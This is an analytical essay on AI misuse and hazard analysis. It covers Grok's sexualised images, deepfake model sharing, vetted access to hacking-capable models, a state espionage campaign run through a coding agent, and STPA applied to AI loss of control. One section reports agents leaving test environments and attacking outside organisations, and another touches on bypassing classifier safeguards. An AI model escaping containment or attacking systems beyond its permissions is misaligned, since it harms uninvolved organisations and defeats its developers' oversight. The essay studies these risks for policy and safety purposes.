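In CCDH's sample, about one image in 200 was a sexualised image of an apparent child. At that rate, the 4.6 million images Grok generated in 11 days included about 23,000 such images, or about 2,100 a day. Gilmour (2026) reported this as one every 41 seconds in *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month, according to research*. A defender of the word "isolated" could truthfully reply that 99.5% of Grok's images were something else, but that percentage doesn't show how many of these images were made.

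The estimate is rough because it depends on only 101 images. Sampling error alone means the true total could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, and that range doesn't account for children the OpenAI model failed to flag. Bouchaud's earlier sample gives a lower rate, with 30 images (0.15%) showing girls or young women in minimal attire. Even at that rate, the 4.6 million images would include about 7,000 such images, or one every two and a quarter minutes, which is far too many to call isolated.

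"Isolated" can also mean unconnected, but the cases were connected. Bouchaud describes a girl who posted a picture of herself with an innocent request to Grok. Under the same post, other users asked for sexualised or degrading versions, and Grok produced them each time. The users didn't need to disguise what they wanted, so by the ease test these were repeated results of one feature.

Dividing by a large enough total can make almost any count look negligible. The Star reports that Musk said Grok had made 5.5 billion images from text prompts in 30 days. The table divides CCDH's estimate of 23,338 images of apparent children by three different totals.

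| Total | Images of apparent children as a share |
|---|---|
| 3 million sexualised images on X in 11 days | 0.8% |
| 4.6 million images of all kinds on X in the same 11 days | 0.5% |
| 5.5 billion images, Musk's figure for 30 days | 0.0004% |

The last figure is meaningless because it compares 11 days of public posts with a month of output that was mostly private. Nobody outside the company knows how many of the 5.5 billion images were harmful. AI Forensics analysed 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority contained nudity or sexual activity, but it doesn't explain how it selected the conversations.

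The first two figures are both correct. The share of all output measures how much of the product's use a restriction would affect, while the count measures how many images could hurt someone. Blocking sexualised images of children, at 0.5% of output, would barely affect ordinary users. A low share is therefore a reason to act on a harm this severe.

Figures also change as people repeat them. Bouchaud found that 2% of all images, about 400, showed someone who looked 18 or younger, and most of these people were not in minimal attire. Kapoor's summary can be read to mean that 2% of the people in minimal attire were minors. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. CCDH's figure was a central estimate, not a minimum, and its definition included swimwear, which may not meet the legal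 definition everywhere.

### Intended use or misuse

AI Forensics concluded that Grok "worked as intended" and also called the episode "foreseeable misuse". These descriptions are hard to reconcile, because the AI Act defines misuse as a departure from the intended purpose. xAI intended Grok to edit photographs on request, but whether it wanted these particular edits is disputed. According to Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, Virginia's attorney general alleges that the company marketed Spicy Mode as a way to produce nudity, while the company blames "bad actors".

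The image counts can't settle that dispute. They do show that users got the result from short, plain requests, which is what the ease test and the EU's new Article 5(1a) address.

### What the fall in January says about separability

The restriction to paying users mainly reduced the number of images generated. Verified accounts made 22% of the images in AI Forensics' data before the restriction and virtually all of them afterwards. The group complained that X was making money from the restriction and had left the capability in place.

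Among the images AI Forensics collected, the share showing people in minimal attire also fell, from about half to less than 10% by 13 and 14 January. Suppose users had been making 100 images a minute, 53 of them of this kind, and went on making the other 47. The 53 would have to fall to about five, a cut of roughly 90%, to bring the share below 10%.

The separability test depends on whether users went on making the other 47, which AI Forensics' percentages don't show. The share could have fallen just as far if the restrictions had also driven away most people who wanted to restore an old photograph. Some of the decline may have come from users losing interest in a joke that had spread within a week. Some users also went elsewhere. The restrictions did not initially cover Grok's own app and website, where people were making far more explicit material.

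The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* describes a Reuters test of Grok. Nine reporters uploaded photographs of themselves and each other, all clothed, and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions. They often told Grok that the person pictured had not consented. In mid-January, Grok complied in 45 of 55 attempts (82%), including 17 in which the reporters had said they would use the images to degrade the person. In late January, it complied in 29 of 43 (67%). The difference between the two rates could be due to chance.

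The reporters gave the same or nearly the same prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined every time. This is better evidence of separability than the fall in Grok's figures, because ChatGPT and Gemini still edit ordinary photographs. It suggests that the developer of a hosted image editor can block plain requests to undress people and still have a useful product. The restrictions on X also suggest this, since the company could apply some of them by country.

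Blocking can still fail. In a later test, Gemini rejected one request but then produced an image of a celebrity trapped in a giant's hand, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. Refusals can also block legitimate uses. A swimwear shop may want to show its own model in next season's bikini, and a filter that uses only the photograph can't determine whether she agreed.

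### Image tools on Hugging Face

Developers who release open models can't rely on a central filter. The model-sharing website Hugging Face also hosts "Spaces", free demonstrations that let visitors run a model in a browser. In *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) examined Spaces for AI Forensics in three ways.

The researchers first collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 kinds of task and had a language model read the source code of those that produce images or video. Only 3% of these Spaces checked the finished image for explicit content, and none checked the user's request or uploaded picture. The researchers then asked nine models behind prominent image-editing Spaces to make the person in an AI-generated photograph topless. Seven did so when given a single plain sentence as the request.

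These tests measure how easy misuse is. To measure actual use, Bouchaud and Semenzin put up their own image-editing Spaces and spent a week logging what visitors typed. The Spaces produced no images and showed every visitor an error message. Of 1,081 distinct submissions, 73% were sexual. Of those, 83% (about 61% of all submissions) were attempts to undress or sexualise the person in the uploaded picture. The rest were mostly routine edits such as removing a background.

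The measured share of requests that target children also depends on the denominator. The report found that 6.7% of sexual requests targeted a minor, which is about 4.9% of all requests. AI Forensics' later technical note, Bouchaud and Faddoul's *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* (2026), puts the figure at up to 4.5% of queries. Most of the difference between 6.7% and 4.5% comes from the different denominators, so comparing them directly could wrongly suggest that the problem had shrunk by a third.

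The 73% is doubtful as a lower bound, though Bouchaud and Semenzin call it one because they had not advertised their Spaces as sexual. Mainstream image editors refuse sexual requests, so the people they turn away may end up on sites that accept them, while someone who wants a background removed can use any editor. The error message could also have inflated the figure. A visitor with a harmless request might have left after one failure, while a visitor with few alternatives might have reworded the request and tried again, and each new wording would count as another submission. To protect privacy, the researchers recorded nothing that identified users, so they can't tell how many people made the 1,081 submissions.

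The figure is still useful for describing demand at a place with hardly any safeguards, but it would be wrong to apply it to image editing as a whole.

Bouchaud and Faddoul suggest a way to better separate harmful uses from legitimate ones. A nudity filter blocks too much, because adults can make explicit images consensually. Their prototype tests whether a tool preserves the identity of the person in an uploaded photograph when it produces an explicit image. A website could use such a test to find undressing tools without removing every tool that can generate nudes. The test would not establish whether the person consented, and it would not affect copies of the tools that people have already downloaded.

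### Downloadable models of real people

Deepfakes had an even higher harmful share when they were rare. In 2019 the company Deeptrace found 14,678 deepfake videos online, nearly twice as many as seven months earlier. IEEE Spectrum's *World’s First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web* reports that 96% were pornographic and that all the people in those were women. At the average rate CCDH estimated, Grok would have posted that many sexualised images in about 75 minutes, though a pornographic video is usually worse than a bikini picture. Deeptrace's percentage covers only finished videos that its researchers could find, so it doesn't measure what share of people who used face-swapping software made pornography with it.

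Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, counted models instead of images. They searched Civitai, a site for sharing image models, and found 34,439 models that their creators had tagged "Celebrity". People had downloaded these almost 15 million times by the end of 2024. Most were small add-ons that teach a general model to draw one person. Creators needed as few as 20 photographs, about 15 minutes and a powerful home computer to make one. Some of the targets were little known, including one with fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram.

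The researchers then examined 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux, two popular families of open models, on Civitai and Hugging Face. They labelled 7.3% of the Stable Diffusion variants and 29% of the Flux variants as deepfake models. Of the deepfake models, 96% depicted women.

The deepfake share depends heavily on whether one counts models or downloads. On Civitai, deepfake models were 35% of the Flux variants but received 21% of the downloads. On Hugging Face, they were 14.5% of the variants and received 3.3% of the downloads. A few prolific creators can raise the share of models even if few people use their work, and one Civitai user had uploaded 975 of the celebrity models. Download counts also don't show how many images people make, since someone may download a model and never run it, or use it to make thousands of pictures.

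Not every deepfake is sexual. Creators on Civitai tagged 14.5% of the celebrity models "sexy" but only 0.2% "nude". Hawkins and colleagues suspect that creators hide sexual purposes because the site forbids explicit pictures of real people, so the tags probably understate sexual use, though we don't know by how much.

Restrictions on one site do not remove the models from circulation. Civitai banned models of real people in 2025 under pressure from payment processors. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users then uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. Hawkins and colleagues had found only 197 deepfake models there in a narrower search in December 2024. Requests may also move between sites. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) found that posts on a 4chan forum, mostly requests for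 fake sexual images of real people, rose after the US Congress passed a law against such images. A fall on one platform, such as the one on X in January, therefore doesn't show that total harm fell by as much.

### What public samples leave out

Public samples are easiest to collect where the harm is most visible. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), another study of 4chan, argues that earlier research overlooked ordinary victims because they are scattered, their images circulate less widely and they attract little public attention. The Grok and Hugging Face samples support this. Only 6% of the images Bouchaud collected from Grok showed public figures, and 3.6% of the requests on Hugging Face involved recognisable people.

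Some samples include only abusive requests, so they can show who the targets are but not how common abuse is. CIR's *Grok'd*, for example, analyses 1,625 requests that the research group had already identified as abusive. The companies hold records that would show how common abuse is, but they don't always cooperate with outside researchers. Marsh's *Sexualized images on X* reports that X blocked research into the problem by AlgorithmWatch, a German research organisation.

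Voice cloning would be even harder to measure this way. A fraudster usually plays a cloned voice to one person over the phone, so there is no public account to sample. The misuse cases that Marchal and colleagues collected can't fill the gap, because they include no harmless uses. A recording is also harder to judge than an image. A picture of a stranger undressed is suspicious in itself, but a cloned voice asking for a bank transfer could be a fraud or a line from a film whose actor agreed to the cloning. To estimate the harmful share, a researcher would need the provider's logs, its records of consent, and some way to learn what happened after the call.

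## Agent releases: when the useful skill and the harmful skill are the same

An agent is a model connected to software that carries out the actions the model chooses. The software returns the result of each action, and the model uses it to choose the next one. An image generator, by contrast, stops after producing a picture, and a person decides what to do with it.

### What an agent adds to a model

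Developers turn a model into an agent by giving it tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Users may also give it accounts, so that it can send email or change files in their name. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes a move from models that completed a few lines of code to models that work alone for hours or even days. Somebody has to decide which actions an agent may take without asking first.

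These additions can change the result of the ease test even if the model stays the same. A chatbot may suggest how to repair a program, but the user has to try the suggestion, read the errors and ask again. An agent does all of this itself, and it can make up for unreliability by trying repeatedly. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is about 88%. In Davis's terms, the user needs less dexterity, which helps both the tired maintainer of a small open-source project and the criminal who can't program.

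Permissions limit what an agent can do with its skill. An agent that can read a company's code but can't connect to the internet may find a serious flaw in the company's website, but it can't attack the site.

### Where repairing a flaw and exploiting it part

A person who wants to repair software and a person who wants to break into it begin with the same work.

| Stage | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
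| Read the code and suspect a flaw | Same | Same |
| Confirm that the flaw is real | Same | Same |
| Judge how serious it is | To decide what to repair first | To decide what is worth attacking |
| Build a working exploit | To use on a test copy or with the owner's permission | To use on somebody else's system |
| Use the result | Report or repair the flaw | Steal, damage or sell |

Defenders and attackers who use the same skill differ in whether they have authorisation, which system they target and what they do with the result. Often none of this information is available to the model. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks a model to "find vulnerabilities in my code". The user may plan to repair the code or attack it, and the code may belong to someone else.

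The research group Epoch AI treats finding a flaw and developing an exploit as separate abilities, and notes that an attacker needs both. A developer might therefore try to keep the first and remove the second. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that exploit development was one of Anthropic's main reasons for restricting its Mythos Preview model, so removing that ability would address one of the company's main concerns.

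But defenders also need exploits, to decide which reported flaws to repair first and to check that a repair worked. Building them is some security firms' main business. Escape, which joined Anthropic's programme for vetted users, writes that making offensive tools "isn't an edge case" for it because its whole platform depends on them. Escape benefits from that access, but its description is accurate, because firms that test their clients' defences have to attack those defences.

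Removing the general skill would sacrifice even more useful ability. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its strength in coding and reasoning. That fits the Kimi K3.1 Pro experiment, in which the model kept most of its hacking ability after Moonshot removed attack material from its training data.

### Anthropic's Mythos models

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not offer it to the public. Anthropic said the general-purpose model could outperform all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software.

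Anthropic said that other developers would soon have similar models and that some might not be committed to using them safely. It wanted defenders to find and repair flaws first, and better safeguards in place before any general release. A company that calls its own model dangerous is also advertising it, so outside tests are useful. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports significant improvement over earlier models in simulated multi-step attacks.

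On 9 June Anthropic released the next version as two products, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, but separate AI systems called classifiers look for requests related to hacking and pass them to a weaker model. Mythos has fewer of these restrictions, and Anthropic offered it only to vetted organisations. In an Anthropic experiment, the classifiers stopped Fable from making any progress on offensive tasks, although the testers did not try to evade them.

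Anthropic called the harm it feared "misuse" and wrote that requests that help a security professional can be dangerous when they come from an attacker. It expected criminals with money at stake to work hard to get past the safeguards, so the word "misuse" did not mean that it thought such harm unusual.

The classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes harmless requests caught by mistake, so it does not measure harmful use. Anthropic did not publish how many interventions involved attackers.

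One week before the launch, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough to release such a model generally, and that it knew of no other developer that had. On 9 June, it called Fable's safeguards robust enough. The last tests may have finished that week, or Anthropic's standard may have been fairly flexible.

Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to both models, and the company turned them off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it believed officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It said the suspected bypass was essentially a request to repair software and had revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. The government's letter gave no details, so this is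 only Anthropic's account. If it is correct, the dispute was partly about whether asking a model to repair software should count as an attack. The government later lifted the controls, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a newer version that is also available only to vetted users.

### OpenAI's tiers for cyber defenders

OpenAI began a programme to vet cyber defenders in February 2026. It said the programme was for defensive work, and it still prohibited data theft, malware, and destructive or unauthorised testing. In April it expanded the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that "risk isn't defined by the model alone" but also depends on the user and their level of access. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) called this a shift from restricting what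 models can do to verifying who can use their most sensitive capabilities.

By May there were three levels, which OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes.

| Access | Intended use | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | General work, including programming | Standard safeguards |
| GPT-5.5 with trusted access | Reviewing code, analysing malware, checking repairs | Fewer refusals for verified defenders |
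| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Specialised work, such as authorised test attacks | Fewest refusals, with stronger checks on users |

OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive than GPT-5.5, and did not intend it to be much more capable. For a vetted customer, the model's skill stayed about the same, but its response changed from what Davis calls "refuse" to "allow". An assessor who measured only how many requests the default version completed would have underestimated what the underlying model could do.

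In August OpenAI introduced two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had been facing high refusal rates from the leading models. Blue offers a general model with fewer restrictions, while Red includes GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI also trained to be more capable at security work. The vetting therefore now controls access to some extra skill as well as to fewer restrictions.

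### An open-source agent and a spying campaign

The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in November 2025 and presented it as a personal assistant. Anyone can download it without vetting, connect it to a language model, and let it read their email, manage their files and run commands on their computer. Its security documentation has mainly covered dangers to the person running it, such as a stranger's message that tricks the agent into revealing private data. It has included less about owners who might use the agent against other people.

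That emphasis makes sense for an assistant that holds its owner's passwords. OpenClaw's hacking skill comes from the model its owner connects. If OpenAI or Anthropic hosts that model, the company's safeguards still apply. If the owner downloaded the model, there may be no one monitoring its use. Assessing OpenClaw without a model would miss most of the hazard, so the two need to be assessed together, including what the model could do with someone's accounts.

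In 2025, a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used the company's commercially available coding agent, Claude Code, for espionage. The group presented its work to the agent as legitimate security testing. It went after about 30 targets around the world, and the AI handled most of the tactical work independently, according to Fortune (2026). Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic disclosed the campaign that November and called it the first documented cyberattack that AI had largely carried out.

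Anthropic had forbidden such use, so this was misuse by the AI Act's definition. But the spies relied on the agent's ability to write and run code for long periods with little supervision, which is also what programmers pay for.

| Release | Stated purpose | Main harms the maker listed | Maker's label | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos models | General-purpose, offered mainly for defence | Attacks on important software | Misuse of a dual-use skill | Vetted users |
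| OpenAI's cyber models | Defensive security | Data theft, malware, unauthorised testing | Misuse of a dual-use skill | Verified users, in tiers |
| OpenClaw | Personal assistant | Attacks on the agent's owner | Security risk | Anyone |
| Claude Code in 2025 | Programming | Cyberattacks, among other banned uses | Misuse | Any customer |

### What vetted access concedes

A developer that vets users is like a shop that sells lock picks only to locksmiths. It has accepted that it can't remove the harmful skill from the model without losing the useful one.

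Some harmful requests are still easy to tell apart from legitimate ones. Cycode, another security firm in Anthropic's programme, describes two categories of blocked activity. Anthropic always prohibits work with little or no defensive use, such as writing ransomware. It can lift the block on high-risk dual-use work, such as exploiting a flaw, for verified users. Honest defenders have almost no use for a model that writes ransomware, but one that refuses to test exploits hinders their work considerably.

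Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers of access that the company has offered since October. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware, and individuals can apply with photo identification. Red Team Access is for organisations that attack systems with permission, and allows each one up to 75 users. Specialized Access covers tests of critical systems such as power grids. It is limited to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. Anthropic forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data in every tier.

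These checks are better at establishing who a user is than at predicting what the user will do. An in-house team applying for Red Team Access must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. OpenAI likewise limits Daybreak to systems that the customer owns, operates or has explicit permission to test. A model can't easily verify that permission, and an employee with a grudge can pass the same identity check as an honest colleague. Anthropic therefore normally requires participants to let it retain data to look for misuse.

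Developers can also give users a model's results without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a service that scans a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. The customer can't use the scan to ask Mythos for an exploit. This separates defence from attack better than an identity check does, but it works only for jobs with a well-defined output. Even then, a list of unrepaired flaws in widely used open-source software would be useful to an attacker.

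### The case for letting defenders go first

Once defenders repair a flaw during their head start, attackers can no longer exploit it, even with better models later. By June, Anthropic's first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The company expected many rivals to have similar models within 6 to 12 months and thought they might release them without adequate safeguards. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, found the restriction reasonable (*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, 2026).

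The benefit of a head start depends on how quickly people can repair the flaws the model finds. Anthropic wrote that the bottleneck was now checking, disclosing and patching flaws. Suppose partners find 10,000 flaws and software maintainers repair 500 a month. After a year, 4,000 are still open, and attackers may have a model that can find them. Users also have to install the repairs. The head start is worth much less if most of the money goes into finding more flaws.

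Vetting might also have made the 2025 espionage campaign harder. The group would have needed a convincing company and identity documents to support its story about security testing. A lone criminal may find those hard to get, but a state can probably supply both.

### Concentrated access, leaks and open models

Vetting gives AI companies a lot of influence over who can defend themselves. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. By June, Anthropic had offered it to about 200, though it thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. A small hospital outside the programme could face the same attackers as a bank inside it. The companies also profit, because vetting lets them sell a model they consider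 too dangerous for general release.

OpenAI wrote that it is neither practical nor appropriate to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. It hopes to rely on objective criteria and automated checks, but somebody still has to choose the criteria. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists reasons Anthropic might refuse an applicant, including the legal environment where the applicant operates and the risk that somebody could compel the applicant to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These precautions are sensible, but they resemble the decisions governments make about weapons exports.

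The objection is weaker for ordinary defensive work now that individuals can apply and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. It remains strong for the higher tiers, which are closed to individuals.

Outsiders can also gain access to restricted models. According to a headline in the trade publication VKTR, an unauthorised group reportedly accessed Anthropic's most dangerous AI days after its launch. Admitting more defenders increases this risk, because each one adds accounts that someone could steal or misuse. Anthropic tries to limit the risk by requiring strong login security and, for higher tiers, background checks.

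Open models further limit the value of vetting, since anyone can download one that is good at hacking, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Even when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* (Nolan, 2026) raised the possibility that the real risks were already present. Anthropic's best public model at the time could also find previously unknown flaws. Vetting probably still delays the most capable attacks while open models remain some months behind, but the case for it weakens as they catch up.

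### When agents left their test environments

These restrictions all assume that harm begins with a harmful user, but in the summer of 2026, agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and attacked outside organisations with no such user involved. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, summarises the companies' disclosures. OpenAI reported in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, and Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

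"Misuse" does not fit these incidents because nobody was using the agents to harm the organisations they attacked. Under Google DeepMind's four areas of risk, the incidents would count as misalignment if the agents knew they were acting against their developers' intentions, and as mistakes if they did not. The brief public accounts do not show which applies. Under the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the incidents would be malfunctions because the systems did not operate as their developers intended. That label is accurate, but it could hide the fact that the agents' hacking skills worked very well and that the failure was in where they used them.

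Vetting users would not have helped either, because the developers ran the tests themselves. The relevant safeguards were limits on what the agents could reach, such as network connections and accounts. A product's classifiers may not protect anyone during testing, especially if the developer has turned them off to measure the model's full ability.

In October the European Commission's AI Office sent both companies requests for information. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says that the companies had volunteered documents, which the office judged insufficient. The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected organisations based in the EU. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it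 was assessing the companies' replies. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales.

The Act exempts research activities, and Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether it covers these cases. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

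Developers need to test dangerous skills before they release a model, and heavy fines could discourage them from testing thoroughly or disclosing what went wrong. But the organisations that the agents attacked had not agreed to take part in the research. US policy on dangerous biology controls the experiments themselves, because a virus can escape from a laboratory by accident. An exemption for AI research is easier to justify when tests stay inside the laboratory than when they reach other people's computers.

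## How to analyse hazards at the level of a capability

No malicious user was directing the agents that broke into other organisations during testing, and their hacking skills worked well, so an assessor who looked only for misuse and broken parts could have missed the danger. Safety engineers have long dealt with equipment that does harm while working properly. Their main tool is hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways a system can lead to harm, which they carry out before or while estimating likelihood.

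### Foreseeable misuse in the safety standards

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC publish *Safety aspects*, a guide for people who write safety standards. The 1999 edition covered a product's whole life, including its reasonably foreseeable misuse. The next edition, published in 2014, defines such misuse as a result of "readily predictable human behaviour", much as the AI Act later did.

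The 2014 edition also sets an order of work. Assessors first identify the likely users and anyone else the product affects, then identify the intended use and assess the foreseeable misuse. After that, they list hazards, estimate the risk from each, and reduce any risk that is not tolerable. They therefore consider misuse before estimating how common it is.

The guide's definition of intended use also helps with general-purpose models. If the supplier provides no information about a product's use, assessors go by how people generally understand and use it, so a supplier could not avoid the definition by saying nothing. If people mostly used an image tool with no stated use to undress people in photos, that would arguably be its intended use.

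Standards for particular industries follow the same approach. ISO 14971, the standard for medical devices (ISO, 2019), places intended use and foreseeable misuse near the start of risk analysis. German manufacturers of machinery must also look beyond the intended use, according to KAN's *Reasonably foreseeable misuse*. The Serbian standards institute's *reasonably foreseeable misuse* (ISS) reproduces a note to one version of the definition, which adds that such misuse can be intentional or unintentional, so malice alone does not take a use out of scope.

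Manufacturers still have a category that resembles "edge case". The Johner Institute, which advises makers of medical devices, calls it "abnormal use" and gives sabotage and gross negligence as examples. Another example is a hospital technician who disables the alarms on a respirator because they are distracting, though a manufacturer could probably have predicted that. Agarwal, who writes about device safety, concedes that manufacturers find it hard to decide what is readily predictable, and that the answer may differ between countries.

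### Analysing a system in which nothing has broken

In many older methods, analysts divide a system into parts and consider how each part could fail. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, points out that listing a system's functions does not help analysts find functions that are unsafe as designed. For example, an image editor that undresses people on request is unsafe even though none of its parts has failed.

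System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and John Thomas explain in the *STPA Handbook* (2018), treats safety as a problem of control. In one of their examples, brake pedals kept breaking in a flight simulator but not in the real aircraft. Pilots pressed the simulator's pedals harder and for longer because it did not reproduce the slight dip of the nose as an aircraft stops, so the best remedy was to correct the software.

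An analyst begins STPA by listing losses, which can be harm to anything a stakeholder values. This is broader than the ISO/IEC guide's definition of harm, which covers health, property and the environment. For a photo editor, the losses could include harm to the privacy and dignity of someone in a photograph who has never used the product.

The analyst then lists hazards. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions and that the designers want to prevent. Two aircraft flying too close together is a hazard, but an aircraft merely being in flight is not, even though it can crash, because aircraft are meant to fly. The handbook also tells analysts to leave words such as "unintended" and "accidental" out of the description. For the photo editor, one hazard would be that the service delivers a realistic nude image of an identifiable person who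 has not consented. This description fits whether the user was malicious or the software added the nudity by mistake.

Next, the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back. In the editor, managers set the filter's rules, the filter decides which requests reach the model, and moderators can suspend accounts. Logs and complaints provide feedback. Drawing the diagram may itself expose a flaw, such as complaints that go only to staff who cannot change the filter.

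The third step is to examine how each control action could be unsafe. The table uses blocking by a filter or a moderator as an example.

| How the action could be unsafe | Example in a photo editor |
|---|---|
| It does not happen | The filter passes a plain request to undress a classmate |
| It happens when it should not | The filter rejects a swimwear shop's pictures, so the shop moves to an editor with no filter |
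| It happens at the wrong time | The filter checks an image after the service has posted it |
| It lasts too long or not long enough | A suspension ends before a moderator has read the complaints |

Finally, the analyst looks for causal scenarios, which explain why an unsafe action might happen. For example, the design might give moderators no way to pass reported images to the engineers who train the filter. Moderators would delete the images, but the filter would keep missing the same kind of request, even though everyone had done their job.

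### What hazard analysis has found in AI systems

Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022), in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*, described how OpenAI assessed Codex, an early model for writing computer code. They measured what Codex could do before analysing its hazards, because nobody yet knew what language models could do. They admitted that this order might seem odd, since engineers usually know what a new machine can do.

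Khlaaf and her co-authors rated each hazard's severity from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor) and its probability from A (frequent) to E (improbable). They gave the use of Codex to help build weapons or aerospace systems a 1E, catastrophic but improbable, because the model could handle only small, tightly specified tasks. It often failed when a prompt involved four or more related variables. Coding agents now work alone for hours, so that rating is out of date even if nobody's intentions have changed. The co-authors also found hazards that involve no misuse. For example, when Codex continued code that contained a mistake, it tended to add more mistakes. They rated this 2B, which is unacceptable under their scheme.

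Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) examined tools that turn text into images in *Beyond the ML Model*, the study closest to the photo editor. They interviewed eight people who built or evaluated such tools and held workshops with 15 artists. They then applied STPA and an older method, failure mode and effects analysis, in which analysts score the ways each step could fail. They found more than 50 possible hazards and failures without knowing the details of any model.

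Some of the hazards were familiar misuses, such as making fake sexual images of people who had not consented. Others were failures within the company. The ethics team might deliver its filtering requirements too late for the product team to use them, or the product team might never see what the output filter was catching. A list of misuses would miss these internal failures, which could lead to a product launching without a working filter.

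Mylius (2025) noted in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* that leading AI developers' safety frameworks mentioned workshops and expert discussions but no systematic method of finding hazards. Mylius applied STPA to a published argument about an AI agent that worked inside an AI company and might leak the company's secrets. In one scenario, staff detect a leak but delay shutting the agent down because of commercial pressure. The managers of a popular photo editor could face the same pressure after the first reports of abuse.

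Timing matters in other studies too. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) warns that people may be too slow to control an AI system, and that a loss can occur even when every component in the control loop works properly. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, combined STPA with two related methods to study a coding agent inside a typical AI company. The public documents they used named someone who could expand the agent's deployment early, but nobody with matching authority to reduce it. They also described how controls can weaken through ordinary work. Staff grant exceptions and remove alerts that never seem to find anything. When the company installs a better model, the monitoring may still be set up for the old one. A filter that blocked 90% of harmful requests last month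 may therefore block a smaller share after an upgrade.

These studies provide better evidence that the methods produce plausible hazards than that the methods outperform a good list of misuses. Rismani, Mylius, Carlucci and their co-authors did not have a second team analyse the same system using an ordinary list. Mylius compared the results with an existing safety argument, but it was only a sketch. Carlucci and colleagues expect other analysts to find different hazards, and declined to rank their own because they lacked operational data. A proper comparison would not take very long, since Rismani's lead author needed only 10 to 12 hours for each analysis.

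The best practical evidence Mylius cites is a pilot at Google, in which two engineers worked part-time for five months and found several defects. Finding these defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. But the pilot concerned the reliability of a service, and preventable incidents are easier to recognise in hindsight.

Developers can use the guideline in *From Silos to Systems* (2024), which adapts STPA to AI. Analysts have also begun to use language models for some of the work, which creates new hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to such tools and found, for example, that one tool could email a report that still had unresolved errors.

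### Capabilities, propensities and affordances in the EU code

In July 2025 the EU published a code of practice that providers of general-purpose AI models can sign. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, signatories with the most advanced models must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) says they repeat this process for each major decision, such as releasing a new model.

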